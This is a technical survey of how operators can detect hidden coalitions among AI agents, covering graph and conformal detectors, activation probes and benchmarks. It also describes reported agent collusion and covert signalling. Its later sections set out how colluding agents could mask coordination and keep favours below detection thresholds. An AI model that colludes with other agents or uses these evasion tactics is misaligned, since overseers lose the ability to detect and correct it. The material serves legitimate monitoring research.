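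BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and on how the agents were connected. An earlier system, *G-Safeguard* (2025), learns from labelled attackers and scored 0.94 or more in the same tests. But when it was trained on one type of attack and tested on another, its AUROC fell to 0.60–0.64, compared with 0.73–0.79 for BlindGuard. The comparison on unfamiliar attacks is more relevant here because nobody has a large collection of labelled coalitions to train on.

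BlindGuard has two weaknesses as a coalition detector. In every test, exactly three agents were compromised, and the system flagged the three with the highest scores. In a team with no attackers, the same rule would flag three innocent agents. The score also depends on most agents being honest. Suppose five of eight reviewers collude and write alike, the three honest ones also write alike, and the two groups' writing has nothing in common. Each colluder then has an average similarity of 5/8 to the team, and each honest reviewer only 3/8, so the honest reviewers look anomalous.

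Zavrak measured how much detection depends on text by training the same kind of network with and without it. The AUROC was 0.917 with the text of tool calls and responses, and 0.64 with only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of each call's arguments. However, the attacks tested mostly changed the contents of tool calls, not the pattern of calls. A coalition may leave more evidence in timing and links, so 0.64 may underestimate how well coalitions can be detected without text.

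Fake product reviews are a closer comparison, because the reviewers have to coordinate. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combined review text with the graph of users and items and the intervals between each user's reviews, which reveal bursts. On one family of attacks by language-model agents, it beat the best text-only detector by 10.9 percentage points on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. The graph and timing therefore seem to improve detection, though the result doesn't show that they would be enough without the text.

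*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by agents working through escape-room puzzles. About a fifth of the actions were wrong. With labelled examples, XGBoost, a standard method, reached an AUROC of 0.88 and G-Safeguard reached 0.83. Among methods that learned only from correct actions, the best graph method reached 0.70, and another got 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Errors in long-range planning were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. These anomalies are honest mistakes, so the results don't measure how well the same detectors would find a coalition, but they are a reason not to expect much from a graph detector without labels.

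### Setting the threshold

Setting the threshold from the scores of innocent runs, as Ghanem does, is called conformal calibration. Its justification is simple. If a new innocent run comes from the same source as *n* calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The monitor can therefore give each new run a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

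If 4 of 999 innocent runs score at least as high as a new run, the new run's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Alerting whenever p is at most 0.01 will flag no more than 1% of innocent runs on average, for any detector and score distribution. With *n* innocent runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 innocent runs.

The guarantee holds on average over both the new runs and the choice of calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs and a 1% target, there is a 14% chance that the monitor's true false-positive rate is above 2%. With 999 runs, the chance is about 0.5%. An unlucky calibration set affects every later decision, because all the p-values depend on it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed a stricter calculation that holds for the particular calibration runs the monitor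 has.

The guarantee fails if the calibration runs differ from the runs the monitor will score. Zhang and colleagues set Skynet's threshold on the same runs that had trained its networks. Networks usually fit their training data better than new data, so a threshold set this way tends to be too low. In their test, however, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1%. Repeated tasks are another problem. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the AUROC of Zavrak's text-free detector rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it had memorised which tools each task used. A monitor should therefore calibrate on many different tasks that the detector has never seen, since a thousand runs of the same ten tasks provide much less information than a thousand runs of different tasks.

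Calibration also limits only false alarms and doesn't ensure that a monitor catches coalitions. Ghanem shows that the share of coalitions a monitor catches can't exceed its false-positive rate plus the total variation distance between the distributions of innocent and collusive traces. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If it is 0.05, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of coalitions.

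### Ten coalitions among 10,000 groups

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 groups of agents, 10 of which are hidden coalitions. If it detects 90% of coalitions and flags 1% of innocent groups, it will catch 9 coalitions and flag about 100 innocent groups, so only about 8% of its alerts will be correct.

Improving the detection rate barely helps, because even a perfect rate would leave the 100 false alarms. The table shows the effect of changing each rate.

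| Coalitions detected | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 83% |

A detector that misses half of all coalitions can be much more useful than one that finds them all, if it raises far fewer false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson similarly concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer intrusions.

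Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many anomalies. Zhang and colleagues report that 99.3% of Skynet's alerts were correct, but their combined test had 808 anomalous runs and only 562 normal ones. If the error rates stayed the same but only 10 of 10,000 groups were coalitions, about 9% of alerts would be correct.

Testing many pairs of agents creates false alarms. 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 50 innocent pairs. Repeated daily, the test raises about 18,000 false alarms a year. These will also arrive in clusters, because one agent that starts behaving oddly can disturb its scores with all 99 others. It makes sense to check whether a single agent explains a cluster before looking for a coalition.

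The strictest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 4,950 pairs below 5%, each pair needs a p-value of about 0.00001, which requires roughly 99,000 calibration runs. It is more practical to control the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of false rejections. Here, that is the expected share of alerts that are wrong.

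The usual procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k* × *q* / *m*, and flags the pairs with the *k* smallest p-values. Here *q* is the acceptable share of false alerts. With 4,950 pairs and *q* = 10%, the monitor could flag 20 pairs if all of them had p-values of 0.0004 or less. Chance alone would produce about two such pairs, or a tenth of those flagged. Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure works for conformal p-values even though they share one calibration set. The proof requires innocent pairs to resemble the calibration data, so the monitor can wrongly flag two honest agents on the same model if the agents in each calibration pair ran on different models.

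### Old coalitions and honest changes

If a coalition was already active when the monitor recorded its baseline, the baseline includes the coalition's links, so they will never register as new. For example, a baseline recorded in the week before the July message board began would have included the agents' heavy use of their shared repository as ordinary behaviour.

Even a coalition with unusual scores becomes harder to detect if it was active in the baseline runs, because its scores raise the threshold. Suppose it was active in 20 of 1,000 baseline runs, and those runs have the 20 highest scores. A threshold that 1% of the baseline exceeds then falls in the middle of the coalition's scores, and the monitor will miss about half of its later runs. If the coalition was active in 100 baseline runs, the monitor will miss about 90%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference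 Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments, where contamination usually makes the test too conservative, so it detects fewer outliers while false alarms stay within their limit.

Deleting every suspicious run from the baseline removes innocent runs too. If the baseline is clean and the monitor discards the most suspicious 1% before setting a 1% threshold, it will flag about 2% of later innocent runs. The same paper proposes having people check a small number of the most suspicious runs, perhaps 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers. That works if an expert can recognise a coalition in a transcript, which is often difficult. It is safer to build the baseline from the declared organisation, or from fresh copies of the agents in separate test runs where they have no chance to form a coalition.

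Legitimate changes cause false alarms. In Ma and colleagues' puzzles, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 never made a planning error but misread 54% of clues, while agents running on GPT-5.4 made planning errors 34% of the time and misread fewer than 2% of clues. If an operator switched from one model to the other, almost every statistic would change even though no agent had done anything suspicious. This is why Ma and colleagues built their benchmark so that anyone can regenerate it for new models.

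New agents can also make existing ones look suspicious. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen*, point out that many graph detectors mix each member's features with those of its neighbours, so when unfamiliar but normal members join, the scores of familiar members linked to them change too. They correct for this by aligning the new data with the old. In a team of agents, this correction might also erase the signs of a coalition that formed as the new agents joined.

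Comparing agents that went through the same change avoids some false alarms. If all eight code reviewers get a new model and all start to send three times as many messages, the upgrade explains the increase. If only two of them start to send each other ten times as many, the upgrade is a poor explanation. Whoever runs the monitor also has to decide how often to update its baseline. A fixed baseline soon goes out of date, but one that updates every week will gradually absorb the behaviour of a slowly growing coalition, even if its members aren't deliberately imitating normal behaviour. It takes little extra effort to keep both baselines and investigate where their results differ.

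### What an alert justifies

When only 8% of alerts are correct, an alert justifies easy checks that do no harm if it is false. The monitor can save the logs before they are overwritten and check whether the flagged agents' model, task or role changed recently. Next, it can compare the agents with copies from another run, or read their messages if it has them. Delaying or replacing an agent disrupts work, so the monitor should complete these checks first.

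A second test can make alerts much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 8 of the 9 coalitions and 1 of the 100 innocent groups will fail both tests, so 89% of the remaining alerts will be right. But repeating the same statistic on another day rules out only chance, because two honest reviewers who share a model will fail it every time. The second test should rule out an explanation that the first left open, as an intervention does.

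Isolating a group after a single alert is rarely sensible. With 11 false alarms for every true one, isolation is justified only if leaving a coalition alone does more than 11 times as much harm as isolating an innocent group. That may be true of agents that can move money or change their own monitoring, but not of agents that sort tickets. BlindGuard cuts a flagged agent's links automatically, which is reasonable in tests where three agents are always compromised but harmful where almost none are. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

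OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced a manageable number of alerts. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, a language model reviewed tens of millions of runs over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from the company's own deliberate tests. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 100,000 false alarms for every ten million runs. The alert count doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor also reads content, which a graph-based detector may not be able to do.

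If an investigation finds an undeclared but harmless structure, the operator should add it to the declared organisation so that the same agents don't keep triggering alerts. The operator first needs to establish who benefits from it, because the monitor will no longer flag the structure once it is declared.

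## What agents' internal activity can add

The methods so far rely on what agents do or write, which often isn't enough to distinguish agents that affect one another from agents that act alike because of a common cause. An operator that runs the models itself can also examine their internal activity. A neural network produces its output through layers of artificial neurons, and the operator can record how strongly each neuron responds. These response strengths are called activations, and the list of them at one layer is called a hidden state.

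Berg and colleagues use hidden states to look for coalitions, which they define as groups of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of agents outside the group. This definition doesn't include the group's aim, so their method can at most find a coordinated group.

### Mutual information between hidden states

The method records every agent's hidden state over many episodes. For each pair of agents, it samples neurons from both, sorts each neuron's activity into eight levels, and averages the mutual information between one agent's neurons and the other's. These averages become the edge weights of a graph, which spectral partitioning splits into two groups. If the average weight within the groups is about the same as the average weight between them, the split is not evidence of coalitions.

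Berg and colleagues tried this on twelve small networks in three groups of four, with two pairs inside each group. In every episode, each agent received one target for its group and one for its pair, then chose one of four actions. It earned rewards for matching its group and its partner. After 20,000 episodes of training, the method cleanly separated one group from the other two in four of five runs. When they applied it again within each part, it found all six pairs in every run. In a longer experiment, two agents swapped groups partway through. Rewards dipped and then returned to their old level, but the graph showed the new groups in all five runs.

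To check for false positives, the researchers separately trained twelve other agents, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule had no contact, but they chose the same action 98.4% of the time when given the same input. Clustering the agents by behaviour produced three false coalitions. The researchers then gave each agent its own random input and measured the agents' hidden states. The weights within groups were almost equal to those between groups (a ratio of 1.01), so the method correctly reported no coalition.

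This comparison is uneven because the behavioural clustering used shared inputs and the hidden-state method used separate ones. With separate inputs, the agents' actions would also have been unrelated, so a behavioural measure of mutual information would have found nothing either. When the researchers measured hidden states with shared inputs, the three false groups appeared too.

Shared inputs also explain the successful detections. In the first experiment, agents never saw one another's actions, and after training each agent's hidden state depended only on its own input. Any mutual information between two agents' hidden states must therefore have come from the targets they shared. If the four possible targets were equally likely, the inputs of two partners shared 4 bits, those of other agents in the same group shared 2 bits, and those of agents in different groups shared none. A graph of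 the inputs alone would therefore show the same groups and pairs. The experiments establish that hidden states can reveal which agents receive the same information, but not that they can distinguish contact between agents from shared inputs. A better test would use agents that exchange messages but otherwise have independent inputs.

The language-model tests are further from real coalitions. Berg and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B short descriptions of four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. They treated the model's hidden state at each name as if it belonged to a separate agent.

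| What the prompts described | What the split followed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | The teams | 5 of 5 |
| One team of four | Nothing consistent | – |
| Two pairs working together, with no team names | The pairs | 5 of 5 |
| Team names that conflicted with who worked together | The team names | 5 of 5 |
| A similar pattern of work, with no team names | Who worked together | 5 of 5 |

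The splits were consistent but rested on small differences. With two named teams, mutual information was about 9% higher within teams than between them. The coalitions also existed only in the prompts, since a single model was reading about four people. Berg and colleagues present these tests as evidence that the method can be applied to language models, not as proof that it finds coalitions among them.

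The conflicting prompts matter most for monitoring. One, for example, put Alice and Bob in the same team but described Alice working closely with Carol. The method split the agents by team name every time. Most agents' prompts state their declared role, so the method might reproduce the declared organisation and miss an alliance that cuts across it. Berg and colleagues suggest removing or controlling for such labels. An operator could feed recorded conversations back to the model without the labels, but the resulting hidden states would come from a situation the agents were never in.

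### Activation probes and NARCBench

An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on activations that already have labels, such as "colluding" and "honest". It usually finds one direction, *d*, along which the two kinds of activation differ most. The score for a new agent with activations *z* is

s = Σ zₖdₖ,

where the sum runs over the neurons and the activations are on a standard scale. With two neurons, activations of 1.5 and 0.5 and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) give a score of 1.5. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 such numbers at each layer.

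Rose and colleagues introduced NARCBench in April 2026 to test whether probes can detect collusion in unfamiliar settings. They trained the probes on runs of 50 committee scenarios in which four agents debate and vote. In half the runs, two of the agents have a private channel and secret instructions to push the worse option. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting, and to the blackjack game with hidden signals. They tried five ways of combining the agents' activations or scores. One takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the lowest two scores from the average of the highest two.

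The table shows the AUROC of the best combination for each model.

| Model | Committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three of the six tasks) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

A monitor would do somewhat worse, because it has to choose a combination in advance. The combination that did best on the other tasks for GPT-OSS-20B was no better than chance for Qwen3-32B. When the researchers increased the number of Qwen3-32B agents from four to eight, the score of the combination that had reached 0.88 fell to between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on how many agents colluded. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusive runs on the six tasks. That figure is rough, because there were only 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate allows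 no false alarms.

The blackjack game provides the strongest case for examining the models' internal activity. The colluders invented a new code for each session. In one, the card counter asked a question when the count was bad, made a brief factual remark when it was neutral, and sounded enthusiastic when it was good. When Claude Sonnet 5 read the transcripts without guidance, it flagged all 40 sessions. When the researchers told it about card counting, it caught 19 of the 20 collusive sessions but also flagged 9 of the 20 honest ones. Unlike the probes, Claude needed examples of such signalling to do better.

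Behaviour also contained some evidence. The partner's bets correlated with the card count at 0.42 on average, while everyone else's correlation was close to zero. But a session lasted only eight hands, and the partner's correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95. A monitor designed to compare bets with the count could have detected the scheme over many sessions, but not reliably in one.

The probes did much worse on collusion that nobody had requested. In one test, two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough of it to check, and they sometimes approved it anyway. Three of the five combinations were no better than chance at detecting this, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, which would make a low score less of a failure. They also tried to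 recreate the sharing of solutions on the July message board, but only four agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs, too few for a useful test.

### Agents that refuse to collude

In the NARCBench training data, every colluder has secret instructions to collude and no honest agent does. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instructions, whatever the agent decided to do. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that refuse. These agents received the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part.

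| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, probe trained the NARCBench way | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers, probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe, after removing the instructions, the refusal note and the private messages | 0.61 |

In the first row, the probe trained with the original method can't tell colluders from refusers at all. The retrained probe can, but it may be relying on the refusal note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman reran the agents' public messages through the model with everything secret removed from its context, so that colluders and refusers had the same kind of prompt as an ordinary honest agent. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in repeats with code review (to 0.75) and with two other models (to 0.77 and 0.80).

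The fall is easy to over-interpret, because removing the instructions also removes the reason for the agent's decision. The model then processes words that a colluder wrote without having a secret plan itself. Even a probe that detected only the decision would probably score much lower in this test.

Comparing agents with identical prompts provides clearer evidence. Some colluders received the instructions but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The retrained probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the colluders acted and 5% of runs with refusers. In another set of runs, the prompt let each agent decide whether to join. The probe ranked agents that joined above those that refused with an AUROC of 0.86, though the refusers still scored well above normal. The probe's score therefore partly reflects the agent's decision, but much of it comes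 from the instructions.

Another kind of detector has the same problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, which averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. Its F1 score was 0.94 when agents acted in rounds and 0.93 when they acted at irregular times, while detectors based on interaction graphs scored 0.72 and 0.38. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step, because the original code was not public, and tested it on their committees. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of agents that had a private channel for an honest purpose, and 19% of agents with no special instructions. An operator that isolated every flagged agent would therefore isolate refusers almost as often as colluders.

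One probe was trained only on agents that were free to choose whether to collude. These agents all had the same instructions, so the probe couldn't use differences in instructions to tell them apart. In new scenarios, it separated agents that joined from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. It was much weaker as a monitor, where its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

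### When a probe is worth having

Activations contain evidence that public messages lack. In 57% of the committee collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best classifier they could from the positions agents took in public, and it caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the retrained probe caught 86%. But an operator that can record an agent's activations can usually read its prompt too, and would find the instructions there. The probe is more useful when the prompt is too long to check or doesn't contain the goal.

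To create a goal of that kind, Mohsin and Rahman trained copies of the model on colluders' replies with the instructions removed. The copies voted for the target 96% of the time, although no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe distinguished them from copies trained on honest replies (AUROC 0.995). However, at the threshold chosen on the earlier runs, it also flagged 21% of runs with the honest copies, so an operator would need to recalibrate it. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have responded to traces of the colluders' writing style instead of a goal.

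### Behavioural detectors can learn the set-up too

A detector that uses only behaviour can make the same mistake. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, without using message content. It separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when it had to separate colluders from refusers, because it had mostly learned which agents had extra instructions.

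The result of the vote can also reveal which committees colluded. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.99, because the researchers counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for the target. The rule can't be applied before the vote. The scores of two language models that read the transcripts fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

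Experiments on private channels are especially prone to testing for the channel instead of the collusion. If 100 colluding pairs have a private channel and 100 honest pairs have none, a detector that flags any pair with private messages will score perfectly. In real use, it will also flag every honest pair that messages privately. The honest pairs in the experiment therefore need the same channel and a legitimate reason to use it. Some agents invited to collude should also refuse, because an invitation and a reply look much the same in a log whether the agent accepts or refuses. A detector that still works under these conditions is more likely to be measuring what the agents did.

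### Who can see inside the agents

Rose and colleagues list several settings in which a monitor would have access to a model's activations. A company can record activations from models it runs itself, including open-weight models. Developers and some outside evaluators can record them before a model's release, and a provider such as OpenAI can record them for models that customers reach only through its service. OpenAI could in principle have used probes on the July agents, nearly all of which ran on one internal model.

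Internal activity is much harder to access when agents belong to different organisations, as on the procurement platform that Ghanem describes. Berg and colleagues' method would require the suppliers to pool hidden states from the same moments, which could expose confidential information. Sharing one probe score per agent would reveal less. But each model needs its own probe, so the scores would need a common scale, and the platform would have to trust suppliers to report them honestly. If several suppliers rented the same model, its provider could compare their agents directly, provided its contracts allowed this and it knew which agents were bidding against each other. Otherwise, the platform has only the bids and their timing.

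## How hidden structure can be masked, and what masking costs

The suppliers' agents choose their own bids and timing, so a group that expects to be monitored can change both. Masking is anything a group does to make its traces look more like those of innocent agents. The group nearly always gives up something to do this, such as speed, accuracy or chances to act.

### What each kind of masking weakens

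| Kind of masking | Measures it weakens most | Usual cost to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer visible links | Message graphs, centrality, spectral partitioning | Slower exchange of information |
| Intermediaries | Centrality, pairwise transfer entropy | Delays, errors and more agents that know the leader |
| Imitation of normal behaviour | Anomaly scores, permutation tests | Most chances to act go unused |
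| Rules agreed in advance | Lagged correlation, transfer entropy | No response to new events |
| Altered records | Any measure that uses the altered log | Every copy of the record has to agree |

A coalition can sometimes cut links between its members without making collusion harder to sustain. MIT News reports the economist Alexander Wolitzky's argument that firms can find it easier to sustain collusion when they don't share pricing information, because a firm tempted to break into a partner's market could do so more effectively if it knew the partner's business. Few visible links between agents are therefore weak evidence that they aren't colluding.

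Using intermediaries has a more predictable drawback. In the earlier copying example, Y repeats X's last choice 90% of the time, and Z repeats Y's last choice equally often. Z therefore matches what X chose two steps before 82% of the time. The transfer entropy from X to Z at that delay is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 from X to Y. A monitor that checks only one-step delays will find no link from X to Z. But the copying errors that help hide X also garble its orders, which reach Z wrongly 18% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if Z copied X directly.

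In *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2021) prove that a network can be structured so that its leaders are guaranteed to rank below their intermediaries on number of links, average distance to everyone else, and betweenness, which was one of the features in the Enron study. They also prove that hiding leaders by adding links to an existing network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A monitor can't rely on that difficulty, because Waniek and colleagues note that simple shortcuts have worked surprisingly well on a similar problem. A better defence is to establish the direction of each link, which their networks leave out. If the arrows show only assignments, a leader can still reach everyone through its intermediaries, so it will rank highest on global reaching centrality.

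Imitation can work even against monitors that read the messages. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of 36 monitor set-ups, at a 5% false-positive rate, caught fewer than half of covert partners' successful attempts to identify each other.

Members who agree on a rule in advance don't need to communicate while they act. The rock-paper-scissors colluders with a secret schedule would have a transfer entropy of about zero, although their moves still share 0.33 bits of mutual information. If they keep the same schedule in every run, the cross-run test will also miss them, because it treats anything fixed between runs as a common cause. But when something unexpected happens, the group must either follow an outdated rule or start communicating.

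Altered records affect every measure at once, but only if the group can change all the copies, which the July agents apparently couldn't.

Each kind of masking leaves some measures intact, so combining several makes sense. Ghanem proposes a detector that merges five types of signal, including timing and patterns of tool calls, so that a group would have to suppress all five at once.

### The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency

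Researchers who study terrorist and criminal groups have tried to calculate which network suits a group that must both communicate and stay hidden. The best-known model comes from Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out its formulas. For a group of *n* members, efficiency is

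I = n(n − 1) / Σ ℓᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path from *i* to *j* and the sum counts each pair in both directions. It equals 1 when everyone has a direct link to everyone else. Secrecy is

S = Σ αᵢuᵢ.

Here αᵢ is the probability that member *i* is the one an investigator finds, and uᵢ is the share of the group that stays hidden afterwards. The best network has the highest I × S.

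Six agents can be arranged in a star, with one agent in the middle, or in a ring. In the star, five of the 15 pairs are one step apart and ten are two steps apart, so I = 15/25 = 0.60. In the ring, six pairs are one step apart, six are two steps apart and three are three steps apart, so I = 15/27 = 0.56.

Suppose an investigator is equally likely to find any member and then discovers all of that member's links. Finding the centre of the star exposes all six agents, while finding an outer member exposes only two. On average, 56% of the star stays hidden, compared with 50% of the ring.

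The documentation for *secrecy_graph*, software that calculates these measures, suggests that equal chances of discovery are a fair assumption early in an operation. Later, well-connected members become easier to find. To account for this, the model makes each member's chance of discovery proportional to its number of links plus one. With this weighting, the investigator finds the star's centre 6 times in 16, and the hidden share of the star falls to 42%. The ring stays at 50% because all its members have two links.

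The table gives I × S for both networks and for a group in which everyone has a link to everyone else.

| What the investigator can do | Star | Ring | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds any member equally often, detects a quarter of its links | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Finds any member equally often, detects all its links | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Finds well-connected members more often, detects all their links | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0 |

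When every member is equally easy to find, the best network is always either the star or the fully linked group. *Terrorist Network* (Nasution and Elfida, 2013) reports that the best network switches from one to the other when the investigator detects half the links. The six agents fit this, since both networks score 0.42 at that point.

When well-connected members are easier to find, Lindelauf and colleagues favour wheels and reinforced rings, which are rings with some extra links. The plain ring loses its advantage as the group grows because messages have further to travel. With ten agents, it scores 0.25 and the star 0.29. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) has a similar result for a leader who designs a network and hides in it from an adversary that can attack one member. The best design is either a ring or a tightly linked core with a loosely linked periphery.

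For AI agents, the chance of detecting a link depends mostly on what the operator logs. The model implies that agents with an unwatched channel should all talk to one another, much as agents did on the July message board. If they knew the operator recorded every message, they would do better with a sparser network.

Real groups don't follow the model closely. According to the 2019 review, the networks behind attacks in Madrid and five places in South-East Asia became denser as the attacks approached and did little to reorganise for secrecy. Pressure from investigators pushed Al-Qaeda to loosen its structure, but this weakened its leaders' control, and the review traces the origin of ISIS to one of the groups that broke away. Oliver (2014), in *Covert networks*, doubts that members usually design their networks, since there is no evidence that they can see the overall structure. Findings also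 conflict on whether members of covert networks have fewer links than other people.

Agents on a shared message board may see more of their own network than human conspirators can, so the model might fit agents better. The increase in density before an attack is probably the more useful finding for a monitor, because a group that stays quiet for weeks may still have to communicate heavily just before it acts.

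### Price-fixing in heavy electrical equipment

In the 1950s, about 40 American manufacturers took part in conspiracies to fix the prices of heavy electrical equipment. Baker and Faulkner's *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993) compared the price-fixing networks for switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, the study's results contradicted what efficiency alone would predict.

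The turbine conspiracy was more centralised than the switchgear and transformer conspiracies, even though turbine deals involved complex decisions, which legal businesses usually handle best with decentralised communication. The other two conspiracies were decentralised, with a buffer between senior and junior members, although their deals were more routine and a hierarchy would have been efficient. One possible explanation is that routine deals needed little management, while complex ones needed a few people to keep negotiating.

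The structure also affected who was convicted. Being heavily involved in a conspiracy raised the probability of a guilty verdict most, followed by taking part in a decentralised conspiracy, being a top executive in the centralised one, and holding a mid-level position in an organisation. Decentralisation therefore didn't protect the conspirators. Centralisation seems to have protected junior members while exposing their leaders, as in a star network, where the centre is the most exposed position.

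The evidence covers only three conspiracies in one industry, and each structure went with a different kind of product. Verdicts also measure what prosecutors could prove, which differs from what a monitor could detect.

Time's *Corporations* reports that the conspiracy had lasted nearly 25 years, according to the government, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, became suspicious of a series of almost identical bids. Some executives then testified about their colleagues in return for immunity. Although the conspirators had hidden their meetings, the customer could still see their bids. An operator can likewise look for evidence of a coalition in the results the coalition produces, but shouldn't count on testimony, since some agents deny collusion that the record confirms.

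### A ceiling on detection

A masked group can still be caught, but how often depends on how far its traces differ from innocent ones. The total variation distance, which set the earlier limit on how many coalitions a monitor can catch, is awkward to calculate for a long log. A more convenient measure is the divergence,

D = Σ p_innocent(x) · ln [ p_innocent(x) / p_guilty(x) ],

where the sum runs over the possible traces *x*. The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The ceiling follows in three steps.

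1. A detector flags some set of possible traces. Its false-positive rate is the probability that innocent agents produce a trace in that set, and its true-positive rate is the same probability for guilty agents. By definition, the two can't differ by more than the total variation distance.
2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality puts that distance at no more than √(D/2).
3. Divergences add up over independent decisions, so *n* decisions with a divergence of D each have a total of nD.

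Together these give

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(nD/2).

Ghanem's example is a divergence of 0.005 nats per decision. A colluding reviewer would produce about that much by approving 55% of its partner's borderline changes when honest reviewers approve half, since 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.005. At a 1% false-positive rate, no detector that sees one decision can catch more than 1% + √(0.005/2), or 6%, of colluding reviewers. Over 100 independent decisions, the divergence adds up to 0.5 nats and the limit rises to 51%.

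The best possible test in this example flags reviewers with unusually many approvals, and its detection rate is far below the 51% ceiling.

| Borderline decisions in the log | Ceiling | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 51% | 9% |
| 400 | No limit | 37% |
| 1,300 | No limit | 90% |

At 400 decisions the ceiling exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out, yet the best test still misses most colluders. Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because they assume the monitor knows which changes are borderline, how often honest reviewers approve them, and that it should count excess approvals.

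A monitor that sees only part of the log has a lower ceiling on detection. Ghanem shows that a monitor that sees a random quarter of the decisions can count on at most a quarter of the divergence, which lowers the ceiling over 100 decisions from 51% to 26%.

### Slow coordination and the square-root law

A colluding reviewer could do its partner fewer favours to avoid detection. The reviewer that approves 55% of borderline changes is doing a favour on one decision in ten and judging the rest honestly. If it does favours on a share *a* of decisions, its approval rate rises by a/2, and each decision adds about a²/2 nats. Over *n* decisions, the ceiling is

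1% + (a/2)√n.

The reviewer must keep *a* at or below 0.1/√*n* to hold the ceiling at 6%, so its total number of favours, *an*, is at most 0.1√*n*. That allows one favour in 100 decisions, ten in 10,000, and a hundred in a million.

This is a version of the square-root law of covert communication, under which the number of bits a sender can hide from an observer generally grows only with the square root of the number of chances to send. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, the pioneering work in this field is a 2013 paper by Bash and colleagues on radio-style channels.

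Under this law, a group that keeps colluding at a steady rate, however low, adds evidence with every decision and will eventually stand out, whereas a group with a fixed amount to do becomes safer by spreading it over more decisions. Ten favours in 100 decisions put the ceiling at 51%, while ten favours in 10,000 put it at 6%. The second group takes longer, though, because it needs a hundred times as many decisions to achieve the same thing. Long observation therefore works well against a cartel that wants a share of every contract, but poorly against agents that need to let through a single piece of malicious code.

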